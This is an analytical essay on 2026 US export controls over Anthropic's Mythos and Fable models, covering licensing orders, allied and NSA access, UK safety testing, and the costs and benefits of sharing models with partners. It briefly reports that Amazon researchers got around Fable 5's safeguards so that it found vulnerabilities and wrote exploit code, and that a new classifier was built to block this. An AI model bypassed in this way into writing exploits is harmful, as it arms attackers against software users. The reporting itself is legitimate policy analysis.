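Anthropic offered its hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations on 7 April 2026. Outsiders gained access to it the same day through a contractor's login. When the company proposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, the White House objected. According to Hindustan Times, some officials wanted to keep enough computing power for the government's own work with the model.

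On 2 June, after weeks of work with the government and industry, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. RUSI points out that the threshold for such models is classified, so other countries cannot tell which models the United States will see first. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to models under powers set out in published law.

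A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few trusted partners. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either. The order applied equally to a customer in Canada and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in California.

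American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*, the order extended this idea from technical knowledge to the use of a model. Checking who logs in would not have been enough to comply, because a foreign employee might also reach the model through a sales platform or coding tool that sends requests to it automatically, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes.

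Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order was meant to keep foreigners out, but it also cut off American defenders. A ministry that shares a model with allies could avoid this by recording each user's nationality and employer when it opens the account. This is practical for a few thousand analysts but not for hundreds of millions of customers.

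### The reasons for the order

Lutnick warned Anthropic of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Neither account involves theft of the weights.

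Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a commercial model. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all could write the same exploit. If so, the order withheld little that Chinese military intelligence could not already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others made a similar argument. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls because comparable abilities existed elsewhere and defenders were losing their best tools.

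The government's strongest reply is that a small bypass may lead to a larger one. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards keep customers from using them. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, added that Anthropic had been slow to cooperate. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, he accuses the company of putting continued sales of the consumer model ahead of safety.

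Even on that view, nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. A Russian officer using a stolen American login would have passed as American, and a British bank's security team would have needed a licence to use the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own software.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce officials had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk and whether he had compared Fable with other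 public models (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered some of these questions at a House hearing in July. He said that the order rested on the government's own risk evaluation and that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need review by other departments. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June executive order (S&P Global (2026)). The executive order calls its scheme voluntary, but companies have good reason to take part after seeing a rival lose its two best models overnight.

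### The return of Fable and Mythos

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. Access depended more on employer than on nationality, so a French engineer could use the model at a listed American company but not at a French power company. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

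He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. DW reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to readmit its foreign partners.

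The US government still influences who gets such models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Anthropic and OpenAI now need its approval for their lists of partners, though a White House official denied that it approves releases. In August the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models but decided to share it only with participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) observes that allies outside the process would have to guess how it works. Publishing the exact tests might help a company or an adversary prepare for them, but publishing a general rule on who gets a model and when could help allied governments plan.

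### Why parts of the NSA lost access

The order concerned foreigners, but parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, also lost access to Mythos 5. The Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had separately declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The two disputes are easy to confuse because some accounts mention both.

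Anthropic's statements support the export order as the cause, because the company disabled the model for every customer when the order arrived. The dates also fit, since the supply-chain designation had not stopped the agency from using the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency was still using Mythos Preview two months after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic in February.

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* also cites the export controls, relying on two unnamed people. One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. An American official quoted by a journalist at The Economist gave a more specific reason why the red teams, who attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, lost access. They were allowed to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, so they lost the model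 along with the programme's other members.

By August officials described the agency's use of Mythos as experimental. The agency was using the model to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". An allied agency that lost access would have had the same problem, but without the influence in Washington to solve it.

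### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

Britain's AI Security Institute had become one of the best-informed outside testers of American models. In April it assessed the first Mythos and found a marked improvement in simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had also been among the few bodies with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

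On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says Anthropic had never excluded the institute before. The company gave no public reason. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says some British officials suspected an American request but had no confirmation. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release, so Anthropic had not singled out Britain.

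The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. But only weeks earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. If the same policy applied to Astra, it may have required foreigners to wait until Americans had tested a model, but it can't have required them to wait until after the release.

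The exclusion did not last. The institute tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and published findings from the tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Fear of theft is a weak reason for keeping out a tester like the institute. It can do much of its work by querying a model on the developer's servers, and Anthropic could have closed its accounts at any time. The institute might leak what it learned, such as a working bypass, but so might an American tester. Wanting to know first how dangerous a model is would be a better reason, but a delay of a few days would be enough for that. A second team may also find faults the first one missed, which matter to American users as much as to British ones.

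### How allies responded

The European Commission answered the June order by calling security a shared concern and warning that measures should not discriminate against partners. In Britain, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect the country, according to the Financial Times report that Minval Politika summarises. Officials worried about the economy as well as national security.

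The minister in the Lords pointed to £1.6 billion for British AI, £500 million of it for AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. RUSI describes plans for a "fully sovereign" British model, backed by BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others, and a European Commission package to develop home-grown tools and infrastructure. It expects restrictions to strengthen these efforts and to push poorer countries towards open models, many of them Chinese. Chile's government had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and the United Arab Emirates had been publishing its Falcon models since 2023.

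These dates weaken the claim that the order set off a wave of national models. Latam-GPT and Falcon came before it, and four days is too short to assemble a £1.6 billion programme. The order more likely helped supporters of existing plans win arguments for funding. It also gave buyers a reason for caution. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the software company Black Duck said that security chiefs around the world were now wary of depending on hosted models that could disappear from the market.

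An ally that is refused a model and adopts a Chinese open model instead may create a weakness for the whole alliance. China would have the original weights, which would help it design attacks on the ally's adapted version. If that version screened traffic on a shared NATO network, the other members would be exposed too.

### Weighing one more partner

If each country holding a model's weights had an independent 1% chance of losing them in any year, the three AUKUS members would have about a 3% chance of at least one loss, and the 32 NATO members about 27%. The weakest member matters more than the average, because one partner with a 10% chance is riskier than ten partners with 1% each. An owner could therefore reduce the danger more by sending security engineers to one careless ally than by turning away several careful ones.

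If p is a partner's yearly chance of leaking the model, L the damage a leak would do and b the yearly benefit of sharing, then sharing is worthwhile roughly when

b > p × L.

Regular retraining lowers L for the drone's recogniser. The benefit can be large if allied drones operate over the same front. Two equally accurate recognisers can still often give different results, so a joint headquarters receiving both would have to decide which to believe. But a paint pattern that fools one recogniser may not fool the other, and an alliance that shared a single recogniser would lose that protection.

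For a hacking model, L is very high, and retraining does not lower it. But an ally can search its own software for flaws without holding the weights. Hosted access keeps p low as long as the owner checks the accounts and watches for extraction, and the owner can cut off access within minutes. The ally then bears most of the remaining risk, because it can lose the tool over a quarrel in Washington. A treaty could guarantee allies a notice period before a shutdown, except in an emergency. Such a term would have kept foreign users from losing access on the evening the order arrived.

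In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain decided the next year to make its own and tested it in 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. But sharing had led to a serious leak during the war, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

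An ally refused a drone recogniser could build its own much more easily than it could build a bomb. It would need pictures, a few graphics cards and some months of work, and Ukraine has already opened its battlefield images to British companies. Withholding the recogniser would therefore gain the owner little time. An ally that wanted to build its own Mythos would need many advanced chips, most of which are designed in America, and Washington could refuse it those as well.
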